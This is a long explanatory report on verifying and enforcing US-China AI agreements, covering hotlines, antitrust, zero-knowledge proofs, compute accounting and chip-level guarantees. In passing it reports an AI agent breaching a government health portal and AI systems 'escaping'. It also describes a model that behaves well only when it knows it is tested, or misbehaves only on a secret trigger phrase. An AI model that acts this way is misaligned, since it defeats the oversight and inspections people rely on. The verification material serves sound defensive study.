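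The best-known example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. American leaders used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. The two governments also reached an agreement on incidents at sea in 1972, and in 1987 they agreed to open permanent centres for reducing nuclear risk. The system later covered cyberattacks, and Barack Obama used it in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

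These measures worked without trust because both sides wanted to avoid an accidental war. Rivals in AI share that interest. Lonergan writes that in spring 2026, during American operations against Iran, a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly started a war between the United States and China. A quick call could help to settle such a case, or to correct one side's misreading of the other's intentions. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat.

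But a state can leave such an arrangement at any time. In 2023, after invading Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing the information about its forces that a European agreement required. Lonergan points out that a break with established habits can at least serve as an early warning. A hotline gives no such warning about a secret AI project, because a state can keep answering calls while its laboratories speed up their work.

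Existing communication lines between Washington and Beijing are also poorly suited to AI. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* notes that one military line requires 48 hours' notice, and that the people at either end lack the expertise to judge how serious an AI incident is.

A new channel needs an agreed threshold for its use as well as experts. In 1963 both sides knew what a nuclear incident was, but AI incidents have no shared definition, as The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) observes. Experts interviewed by VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack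 that shuts down a hospital. An agent that broke into an American company's servers and did little damage would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

A low threshold for reporting incidents would produce so many reports that officials might overlook the important one, while a high threshold might leave the line unused until a crisis had begun. Without a threshold, neither side could infer anything from the other's silence. If both sides had promised to report a certain kind of incident and one discovered that the other had hidden one, it would at least learn something about its rival's honesty.

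Governments also have to hear about incidents before they can report them, so Triolo says each country would need rules requiring its own companies to report. In Australia, for example, an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal in June 2026, but the government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Even with such rules, a government may hesitate to report, because describing how an AI system escaped also reveals what it can do. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

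Godek and Elmgren find in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that earlier talks between the United States and China lasted when meetings were regular, the subject was narrow and both sides saw some value in them. A channel for discussing AI incidents could meet those conditions. It would make an accidental war less likely, but it would give China little reason to stop fearing an American victory in the AI race.

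### Proposals from other countries

Other countries besides China are also behind the United States, and a direct line between Washington and Beijing does nothing for them. Shortly before the September summit, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" alongside the UN General Assembly. The Tribune lists Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among the signatories. The leaders want companies to publish safety protocols, with mandatory testing and outside review, and governments to report serious incidents to one another. They also ask the UN to consider a body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could set standards and verify compliance.

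This goes further than anything Washington and Beijing have agreed to, because it includes verification. But neither signed it, nor did Britain, India, Japan or South Korea. The signatories can regulate AI in their own markets, but they cannot inspect American or Chinese laboratories without permission.

Britain has since proposed an agreement through the G20, which includes both leading powers, the United States and China. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office says that Andy Burnham will use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. G20 members usually act by consensus, so including both powers may require vague wording. The independent checks are most worth defending in the negotiations because the other three commitments rely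 largely on each government's word.

### Can companies promise to slow down together?

Companies build most frontier AI, so a promise by the American government would mean little if those companies raced ahead anyway. Foreign governments may also see these companies as part of the state. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American power.

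In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier" through action inside companies, among companies and governments, and eventually worldwide. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, considers the worldwide part the hardest, but co-operation among companies also faces a legal obstacle. Courts will not enforce a contract between companies that breaks competition law, and customers can sue the companies that signed it.

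The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade in the United States. Courts usually treat a pact between competitors to limit output as illegal in itself, and an agreement to delay better AI models could look very much like one. Good intentions may not excuse such an agreement, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

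On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The suit may well fail, because courts normally want more evidence of an agreement than similar public statements. But a joint pause with dates and terms would supply the evidence that these plaintiffs seem to lack.

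Each company is still free to pause on its own, as OpenAI did twice in 2026, and to ask the government to regulate the whole industry. Sharing safety research carries less antitrust risk than agreeing on release dates. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would show companies what officials are likely to tolerate, but it would not stop private plaintiffs such as the subscribers from suing.

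A law that slowed every American developer would avoid the antitrust problem, since the companies would be obeying the government rather than agreeing with one another. But it would not slow Chinese developers, and Wagman argues that neither country will hold back unless it is confident that the other is holding back too. She proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs, such as rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI systems do by themselves, and on which work must slow or stop when those signs appear. They would then not have to negotiate a permanent limit on the speed of development. But a foreign government could not easily see the most important of these signs, which is also a problem with a red line at recursion.

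## How can rivals check each other's AI work without learning its secrets?

A government could let foreign inspectors into its AI laboratories to see how much of the research AI systems were doing, but governments rarely accept such intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this reluctance is the main obstacle to arms control in general. Monitoring has to reveal enough to catch a state that cheats, without revealing so much that it helps the other side win a war. Zero-knowledge proofs, like the age check that hides a visitor's date of birth, may make it easier to do both.

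### Why states refuse inspectors

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm in secret while another tries to detect it. Suppose a secret programme costs 0.1 a year, has a 20% chance of succeeding in any year, and, if it succeeds, would leave the first state 3 better off than if the deal collapsed. If future payoffs aren't discounted, a year of cheating has an expected gain of 0.2 × 3 − 0.1 = 0.5. But the state would lose the rewards of the deal, worth 1, if the programme succeeded or the other side discovered it. If the other side discovers an unfinished programme with probability *t*, the expected loss is 0.2 + 0.8*t*, so cheating has no net expected gain if *t* is at least 37.5%.

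Spies and satellites may be able to check whether a state is complying with a deal. If they can't, the state has to open its bases to inspectors, and what they see may lead their government to prefer an attack to the deal. In the worst case, any inspection strict enough to prevent cheating also invites an attack, so no deal is possible.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three periods that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other countries therefore never became sure Iraq had given up its weapons programmes, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed weaknesses in its forces.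 The most successful agreement of that time limited the building of the largest warships, which each side could check by spying.

AI is harder to check than warships because satellites cannot show what a data centre's chips are computing, and inspectors inside the building might learn which cables and cooling pumps would be the best targets for sabotage.

### A zero-knowledge test for nuclear warheads

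Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. Under existing treaties, they count missiles and bombers, but deeper cuts to arsenals would require them to confirm that an object in a container is a real warhead. An image of the object's inside would show whether it is, but would also reveal the warhead's design.

*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) explains its method with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that both contain the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large, random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles in each bucket. If the buckets match within all nine pairs, the tenth pair probably matches too, since Alice could not know which pair he would leave. She then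 pours one bag into each of the last two buckets, and Bob counts again. Equal totals show that the bags held the same number of marbles, but Bob learns almost nothing about what that number was.

In the version that the same three researchers published in Nature, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), neutrons replace the marbles:

1. The host sends neutrons through a warhead and records how many reach each detector. The inspector is not present.
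2. The host preloads fresh sets of detectors with the "negative" of that image. If the two sides have agreed on a total of 1,200 and the warhead lets 700 neutrons through to a detector, the host preloads that detector with 500.
3. The inspector decides at random which preloaded set goes behind a trusted reference warhead and which goes behind the item under test.
4. The host exposes both items to the neutrons, and the inspector reads the totals. If both are genuine, every detector shows about 1,200.

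The inspector learns nothing about the design because she would see the same flat image with nothing in the beam. A host with a fake could prepare a negative of the fake, but would not know which item the inspector would use it on. With one fake and one reference warhead, the host has a 50% chance of escaping detection in one round and about a 3% chance over five rounds.

With more items, the inspector is more likely to catch cheating in each round. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) considers a host that presents nine fakes and one reference warhead. The inspector has only a 10% chance of pairing the reference warhead with the one genuine negative. If the inspector misses the mismatch in a tenth of the other cases, the host escapes detection with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%.

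Philippe and colleagues also built a simple version, with aluminium and steel cubes in place of a warhead. When the cubes were in the right pattern, the seven detectors showed only random variation around the agreed total. Three of four altered patterns stood out. The fourth, in which an aluminium cube replaced a steel one, was less clear, as a result that unusual would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time. The test supports the principle, but the team has yet to show that the method works on nuclear materials.

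The method also depends on inspectors knowing that the reference item is a real warhead. If they cannot be sure, all the items could be identical empty containers, as Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues point out in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review for Sandia National Laboratories. A failed test leaks secrets, because an uneven image shows part of the preload. Even an honest host could lose secrets this way if a detector was slightly out of position. Computers avoid this last problem because digital data has no alignment errors, but AI rivals still need a trusted reference to compare the data with.

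### Fixing a training record in advance

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme for monitoring the compute used in AI training. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were working on, and developers would keep records showing how they had produced those weights. Governments would also track chip supplies so that nobody could build up a secret stock. Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud then studied how a developer could prove which data it had used. One of their methods uses the fact that a model temporarily fits data unusually well just after training on it. A checker can therefore test whether a saved copy of the model has just trained on the data in the record.

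Such schemes can use a hash commitment. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and changing one character of the file produces a completely different fingerprint. As long as the hash function is sound, a developer that has handed over a fingerprint cannot later produce a different file that matches it. A check might work as follows:

1. The developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals during training, which divides the run into segments. It also keeps the data, code and settings for each segment.
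2. It takes a fingerprint of each segment's record, then combines the fingerprints in pairs, and the results in pairs again, until only one is left. It gives this one to its rival.
3. The rival chooses segments at random, and the developer reveals their records.
4. A checker reruns these segments from the saved starting weights and compares the results with the saved end weights.

Pairing the fingerprints this way produces what cryptographers call a Merkle tree, which lets the developer reveal one segment without revealing the rest. In a run with a million segments, the developer can show that a segment belongs to the original record by providing about 20 other fingerprints.

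If the developer has falsified a share *f* of the segments, *n* random checks find at least one false segment with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If 1% are false, 300 checks find one about 95% of the time. If 0.1% are false, 300 checks find one only about 26% of the time, and the checker would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance. In a million-segment run, 3,000 checks would repeat only 0.3% of the work.

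But a developer may need only one false segment. It could train a model in secret, insert the finished weights into the declared run, and claim that a single segment had produced them. If the run had a million segments, checking 300 at random would catch the false one only 0.03% of the time, so the checker should also examine segments where the weights or the model's performance changed unusually fast.

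The developer must not be able to influence the random choice. If it could calculate from its own fingerprint which segments the rival would check, it could keep changing trivial details until the selection included no false segments. If the checks catch false segments 95% of the time, this would take about 20 attempts on average. The two sides can prevent this by using a source of randomness that neither controls, and using it only after the developer has handed over the fingerprint.

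Even an honest rerun of a segment may differ slightly from the record. AI models normally use floating-point numbers, which round each result, and Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, notes that the outcome can change with the software, the batch size or the order of additions. The checker therefore has to allow small differences, which a cheat could exploit. *TOPLOC* addresses this problem in the simpler case of checking a model's answers, using compact fingerprints of the model's intermediate results. In tests, the fingerprints tolerated different hardware and caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision. But a hostile state would look for subtler changes than a company that swapped in a cheaper model.

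The rival also cannot rerun the jobs itself, because it would receive a copy of the weights. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, but say this would be hard to achieve. They also describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre shows that it has too little unaccounted-for chip time to break the rules. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If checks account for 7 million of them, at most 200,000 are left for a forbidden training run. This is easier than proving every detail of every job, and it may be enough if the limit on training is high.

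### Proving that a model produced an answer

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computer followed a program correctly without anyone rerunning it. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works for AI models. The developer turns the model's numbers into whole numbers and writes its additions and multiplications as polynomial equations. For other operations, the developer shows that each pair of input and output appears in a public table. The developer also commits to the weights and the intermediate results, so that it cannot change them during the proof.

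A large model produces too many equations to check one by one. Many systems therefore use the sumcheck protocol, which can check an enormous sum in a few steps. For example, the developer might claim that the values of the polynomial *h*(*x*, *y*) = 2*x* + 3*y* + *xy* add up to 11 over the four cases in which *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1.

1. The developer adds the cases *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 and sends the result, 5*x* + 3. The checker puts in *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 and gets 3 + 8 = 11, as claimed.
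2. The checker picks a random number for *x*, say 4. The developer's formula gives 5 × 4 + 3 = 23.
3. The developer sends *h*(4, *y*), which is 8 + 7*y*. The checker puts in 0 and 1 and gets 8 + 15 = 23, as required.
4. The checker picks a random number for *y*, say 5. The formula gives 43, and so does *h*(4, 5).

To claim 12 instead of 11, the developer must send a false formula in the first step. Two different straight lines meet at most at one point, so if the checker picks *x* from billions of numbers, the false formula will almost certainly give a wrong value. The developer must then send another false formula to support that value, and the final comparison exposes it. Each extra variable adds one round but doubles the number of terms, so 30 rounds can check a sum of more than a billion terms. The developer can add random masks to keep the checker from learning anything about the weights.

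The developer can also derive the "random" numbers from a hash of its own messages, then publish one proof that anybody can check. Five rivals can all check the same proof, whereas the warhead test convinces only the inspector who made the random choices. The developer can't realistically keep trying until a lie succeeds, because the chance of success is too small. In Solberg's system, it is about 1 in 2¹⁰³ for each attempt at an interactive proof.

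Until recently, such proofs took far too long for large models. An early system called zkCNN took 88 seconds for an image classifier with 15 million parameters, according to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026). In 2024, zkLLM proved an answer from a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. When Sanjaya and colleagues tested another system, zkGPT, on the small model GPT-2, a proof for 64 tokens (the word fragments that models process) took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long as running the model.

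Two systems released in November 2026 are much faster. Anthropic built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Most of the table's figures for FlashProve come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Solberg's Sable handles smaller models but longer texts.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
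|---|---|---|
| Largest model proved | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token | 32 billion parameters, all active |
| Speed on one AI chip | About 110 tokens a second | About 44 tokens a second |
| Chip time compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Size of a proof | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
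| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Checks random choices of words | No | Yes |

The comparisons of chip time use different baselines, so they don't show which system is more efficient. Progress is clearer on a single model, Maverick. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 of its tokens, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve needs about nine seconds at its average speed.

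Rivals need to keep their models' weights secret. Solberg estimates that Sable would leak a secret model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, so for now it suits only models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and Anthropic warns that the time a proof takes might leak some information about the weights.

Both systems prove the output of an integer version of the model, whose output can differ from the ordinary model's. Sable's integer version of a 32-billion-parameter model gave the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 replies from an ordinary version of Maverick matched the integer version's first choice at every token. A developer that wants to offer proofs therefore has to serve the integer version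 and can't just add proofs to the service it already runs.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI in use, concluded in September that such proofs still needed research before anyone could use them on frontier models, mainly because of their cost. FlashProve weakens that objection but doesn't remove it. If a proof costs 72 times as much as the answer, proving every answer would be too expensive. Proving 1% of answers would add 72% to the cost of running the model, and proving 0.1% would add about 7%.

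Checking just 0.1% of a company's AI answers could be enough to catch cheating. Suppose the company gives a million answers and commits to them all. An inspector then picks 1,000 at random, and the company has to prove that they came from the model it claims to have used. If it secretly used another model for 1% of the answers, the inspector would catch it more than 99.99% of the time. A government that had agreed to deploy only approved models could use this method to reassure a rival.

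Faster methods check only part of each calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), a server commits to every intermediate value and then reveals a few that the checker picks. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM needed 388 seconds for a full proof. But the server must also reveal the weights used in the selected steps, which rivals would want to avoid. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the server instead commits to its work and then proves that it computed randomly chosen layers correctly. This method has been run on a model with 70 billion parameters, but only once.

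### Proving how a developer trained a model

A proof that a model gave a certain answer does not show how much compute was used to train it. A zero-knowledge proof of training would show that a developer had followed a stated procedure on data it had committed to, without revealing the data or the weights. This is much harder than proving an answer because a training run has a great many steps, and each one includes running the model, calculating how each weight affected the error, and updating the weights.

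*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, an earlier system, took 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. At that speed, a run of 100,000 steps would take about 2.8 years. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that zkDL, which uses graphics chips, needed less than a second per step for a different network of about the same size. That would cut the time to about a day, but Maverick is 40,000 times larger than either network.

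Researchers have gone furthest with fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model. *VeriLoRA* (2025) took 122 to 249 seconds to produce proofs that cover the backward calculations and the updates for models with up to 13 billion parameters. Such proofs could help check an agreement not to adapt a model for a forbidden use. For limits on large training runs, hash commitments with random reruns are more realistic for now, because they avoid the computation needed to prove each step.

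### Computing together on secret data

Rivals can also use secure multi-party computation to learn something about their combined data, such as how many AI chips they have in total, without telling one another their own numbers. Suppose A has 40,000 chips, B has 70,000 and C has 90,000. Each power splits its number, in thousands, into three random-looking parts, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. They keep only the last three digits of every sum, so A's parts add up to 2,040, which counts as 40.

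| | Part held by A | Part held by B | Part held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's 40 | 312 | 905 | 823 |
| B's 70 | 641 | 220 | 209 |
| C's 90 | 118 | 457 | 515 |
| Sum announced | 71 | 582 | 547 |

The announced sums add up to 1,200, which counts as 200, so the three have 200,000 chips in total. None of them can work out another's number from the parts it holds. But if B and C share their numbers, they can subtract them from the total to find A's. With only two powers, each can find the other's number by subtracting its own from the total. The powers could instead compute only whether the total exceeds a limit, which reveals less but requires more messages. Running a large AI model this way takes far more communication still.

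Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that privacy methods can also reduce the resources needed for checking. For example, a server that cannot read the requests it processes cannot tell which are tests, so it cannot behave well only on those.

Homomorphic encryption lets one party compute on another's data while the data stays encrypted. In a toy version, Alice encrypts a number by cubing it and keeping the remainder after division by 33. This turns 3 into 27 and 5 into 26. Bob multiplies 27 by 26 and keeps the remainder, 9. Alice decrypts Bob's result by raising 9 to her secret exponent, 7, and keeping the remainder, 15, which is 3 × 5. Schemes for AI use far larger numbers and can add as well as multiply.

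Foresight Institute's *Gaming the Future* describes a proposal by Andrew Trask for training AI on different parties' data. Alice encrypts her neural network and sends it to Bob, who trains it on his data and returns it. She decrypts it, re-encrypts it with a different key and sends it to Carol, who does the same with her data. Bob and Carol cannot copy the network, and Alice never receives their data.

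The proposal protects Alice better than it protects the others. Trained models can memorise examples, so Alice might recover some of Bob's data from the network he returns. She also has no proof that Bob used the data he promised. If an inspector tested an encrypted model, only the model's owner could decrypt the score, so the owner would have to prove that it had reported the score correctly.

A private evaluation has to protect both the developer's weights and the inspector's questions. *zkLLMPoT* describes a method for this, although its title suggests a proof of the training process. The developer commits to its model, the inspector then chooses the test texts, and the developer proves the score. Because the commitment comes first, the developer cannot train the model to pass. Liang and colleagues added up the times for separate parts of the calculation and estimate that each proof would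 take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion.

But the developer sees the questions, so the inspector can use them only once. She may not want to reveal them at all if they show what her government knows about biological weapons. A secure enclave could protect both sides. The developer sends encrypted weights to a protected part of a chip, and the inspector sends encrypted questions. The chip first provides a signed statement of which program it is running, and both sides release their decryption keys only if it is the one they agreed on. The program returns only a score, since longer outputs could leak the weights.

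Scher and Thiergart expect basic versions of chip-based checking to be available soon, because some Nvidia chips already support protected computing. This method needs much less computing power than a mathematical proof, since the chip runs the model almost normally. But both sides have to trust the chip, which may not be secure enough against a state determined to break into it.

### What a valid proof leaves open

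No proof about declared chips can rule out a forbidden training run on undeclared ones, so rivals would also need ways to count chips and find hidden data centres.

Proofs also depend on honest inputs. In the chip-counting example, B could enter 30 instead of 70, and the total would be 40,000 chips too low. A developer could likewise commit to its second-best model, let inspectors evaluate it, and prove that it served exactly that model to the public. Every proof would be valid, but the inspectors would learn nothing about the model that matters most to rivals worried about recursive self-improvement, the stronger one that the developer kept for its own research.

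A proof also cannot show that a model is safe. Liang and colleagues warn against treating a proved score as a broader guarantee of safety. Suppose a developer proves that its model behaved well on 1,000 random requests. A model that misbehaved on 0.3% of requests would pass that test about 5% of the time, and in a billion uses it would misbehave about 3 million times. A model that misbehaves only when a request contains a secret phrase would almost certainly pass, however many random requests the inspector tried.

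## Can chips and inspections enforce an agreement?

In September 2026, David Sacks, one of Donald Trump's main advisers on AI, said it would be impossible to verify whether China was keeping any promise about AI. According to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), he said the nuclear rivalry with the Soviet Union was different: "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify."

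Sacks called talks worthwhile in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*, published in May. He also described the 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to keep AI away from nuclear weapons systems as a success, although it had no means of verification. But he thinks fears about AI are overblown, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, which gives him little reason to accept foreign inspectors.

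His point about trust is weak. Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026) that American and Soviet leaders deeply distrusted each other but still agreed in the START treaties to invasive monitoring of nuclear sites.

His point about verification has better support. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe a treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz argue that arms control relies on physical measurements like this, which trained experts can check independently, and that no equivalent test can show in advance whether an AI system will do harm.

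Many proposed AI agreements would limit how much compute a state may use for training. Inspectors can count the physical chips that provide this compute, but it is harder to find out what those chips are used for and whether there are undeclared ones.

### A rule built into the chip

A hardware-enabled guarantee is a rule about AI use that is built into the chips and that outsiders can check. The best-known proposal is from Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, who call their design FlexHEG. It has two main parts:

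- The guarantee processor is a small secure computer that sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can read all the data and instructions that pass in either direction.
- The enclosure surrounds the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. If someone tries to open it, a separate mechanism wipes the secret key with which the processor signs its statements. It can also burn out tiny fuses so that the chip never works again.

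The design is "flexible" because states can change the rules with software updates. They could require the processors only to record and prove what the chips did, or also to refuse forbidden work. Each update would expire after, say, three months, and the chip would stop if its owner did not install the next one. This would be more reliable than sending a command to stop, which the owner could block because they control what reaches the chip. The owner can't forge a new update because updates need other people's signatures.

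The required signatures could come from several states. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a basic arrangement in which a few major states or blocs must all sign any change to the rules, but a majority can extend the existing rules. One state can therefore veto a new rule, but it cannot shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign an extension. Smaller states could form a bloc with its own signature.

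Owners could also use the chips to make binding promises without a common rule-making body. A state would lock its chips into a rule for a fixed time, and its rivals could verify that it could not remove the rule early. Two rivals could take turns locking a small share of their chips, so that neither had to take the whole risk first. If both had promised to renew well before the expiry date, a missed renewal would give some warning.

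### Proving a limit and sharing a model

Suppose a treaty limits any training run to 10²⁶ calculations. A developer trains a model on 10,000 chips, each of which performs 5 × 10²¹ calculations over about five months. Each guarantee processor counts its chip's share and attaches a signed receipt to the result it passes on. The processors add up the receipts to get 5 × 10²⁵, but the final receipt shows only that the model took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations. The rival learns that the developer kept to the limit, but not the exact total or how it trained the model.

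A developer could still try to get around the count by combining several models that were each trained below the limit, moving a model to ordinary chips and continuing training there, or using training data that took a great deal of hidden computing to produce. The chips could block the second route by releasing a model's weights only to chips with a guarantee processor. Petrie and colleagues think the other problems are manageable, partly because a system made of separate smaller models should perform worse than one large model. Cautious negotiators would set the limit lower to allow for these tricks.

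FlexHEG chips could also let a follower state run a leading state's model. The leader would encrypt the model so that only certain chips in the follower's data centre could decrypt it. The follower could then use the model without showing the leader its questions, and the leader could not take the model back. But the follower could not copy the weights or remove the safeguards.

This would partly solve the commitment problem, because the follower would already hold part of what the leader had promised it. But the follower would have only that model, and the leader might soon have a much better one. Aarne and Petrie consider a rule that blocks the leader from using a new model until it has shared that model, but they think this would be hard to implement without a trusted third party. The leader also has reason to hesitate, because the follower could train a model on the shared model's answers.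 The Associated Press reports that the United States already accuses China of extracting capabilities from American AI systems.

### Two signatures out of three

States might want to allow some training runs above the limit, provided that others approve. Suppose states A, B and C agree that any such run needs signatures from two of them. Every guarantee processor stores the three states' public keys, which let it check their signatures. To start a run, A writes and signs a licence that names the chips, the amount of compute and an expiry date, then sends it to B and C. The chips start work once either of them signs. If both refuse, the chips will not do the run, even though they are in A's own data centre.

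The table compares this rule with one that requires all three signatures. It assumes that B and C each independently approve 80% of A's harmless runs and mistakenly approve 10% of its dangerous ones.

| | Two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a harmless run goes ahead | 96% | 64% |
| Chance that a dangerous run goes ahead | 19% | 1% |
| Can one state block a run alone? | No | Yes |
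| If one state loses its key | The other two can still approve runs | No run can go ahead |
| Keys A must steal to approve its own runs | One | Two |

The two-of-three rule is more convenient, but its fairness depends on who the three signers are. If A and C were allies, they could approve each other's runs and reject all of B's. China would be unlikely to accept such a rule if the other two signers were the United States and a bloc of its allies. Two leading states could also approve each other's runs and leave the third behind.

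A state that is behind would therefore probably insist on a veto. Aarne and Petrie expect states to use vetoes rarely. They see the veto mainly as a way for a lagging state to make the leader slow down or share its technology, and compare it to a less violent version of MAIM. A threat to veto would be more credible than a threat of sabotage, because refusing to sign is not an act of war.

Such a rule could not permanently bind a state that can make its own AI chips. The state could start producing chips without guarantees, though building a large stock would take time and give its rivals a chance to react.

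### Old chips and hidden switches

AI chips already in use lack guarantee processors. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of these chips, based largely on chipmakers' records, after which states could recall some and add the missing protections. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers building the protections into new chips, adding hardware to existing ones, and changing only the firmware or software. One compromise is to replace a server's network card with a secure processor that controls everything entering and leaving the server.

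In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version for existing chips in less than two years. But in 2026 Barnett still described work on monitoring chips as early and said it had to get beyond prototypes and demonstrations. Petrie and colleagues think protection good enough for rival states could take several years.

Getting states to trust the chips may be harder than engineering them. If a chip needs its licence renewed regularly to keep working, whoever issues the licence can disable the chip by withholding it. A state might also fear that the chip contains a hidden off-switch, or a back door through which a rival could read its data. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two US encryption standards. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, so Chinese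 officials would have reason to worry.

States could publish the whole design and require engineers from both sides to justify every choice. They could also use two guarantee processors, one made by each bloc, and have the chip lock itself if their outputs differed. A back door would then work only if both blocs had built it in. Aarne and Petrie suggest that duplicating the security parts might raise their share of the system's cost from 5% to 10%, which seems affordable for an agreement of this importance. States could limit the harm from an off-switch by having the chips always permit small clusters and certain approved tasks, but they might be unable to correct a mistake in those permanent permissions.

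Inspectors would also need to monitor chip factories. Suppose they take apart one in every thousand finished chips. If a factory had secretly altered 1,000 chips, inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. If it had altered only 100, the chance would be less than 10%. A state needs thousands of altered chips for a large forbidden training run, but might need only one to steal a model that a rival had entrusted to it. Factory tests are therefore better at enforcing a limit on training than at protecting a shared model.

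### What the attacks on secure enclaves mean

In 2025 researchers disclosed TEE.fail and Battering RAM, two physical attacks on secure enclaves, which are meant to hide data even from a machine's owner. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), both extracted secrets by exploiting a weakness in how current enclaves encrypt data in main memory. The attackers had to install a device inside the machine. Manufacturers cannot fix the weakness with a software update, because the fix requires changes to the processor itself. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one manufacturer's enclaves, also lists an attack called BadRAM, which researchers presented at a security conference in 2025.

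*TEE Anchor* notes that closely guarded data centres are better protected, because an outsider would struggle to reach the machines. This protection reassures a company that rents computers from a cloud provider, but is much less reassuring to rival states, because the most likely attacker is the state that owns the data centre and employs its guards.

Today's enclaves could still help if both sides guarded the machines. For example, the two sides could evaluate each other's models on a small cluster that neither could enter alone. The FlexHEG design protects better than these enclaves because its memory is inside the enclosure, so an attacker would have to break in without triggering the tamper response. But Aarne and Petrie do not expect the first enclosures to resist an owner with unrestricted access and plenty of time. They propose that inspectors check randomly chosen chips for damage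 and that owners be required to explain any period when a chip was switched off.

### Finding chips that nobody has declared

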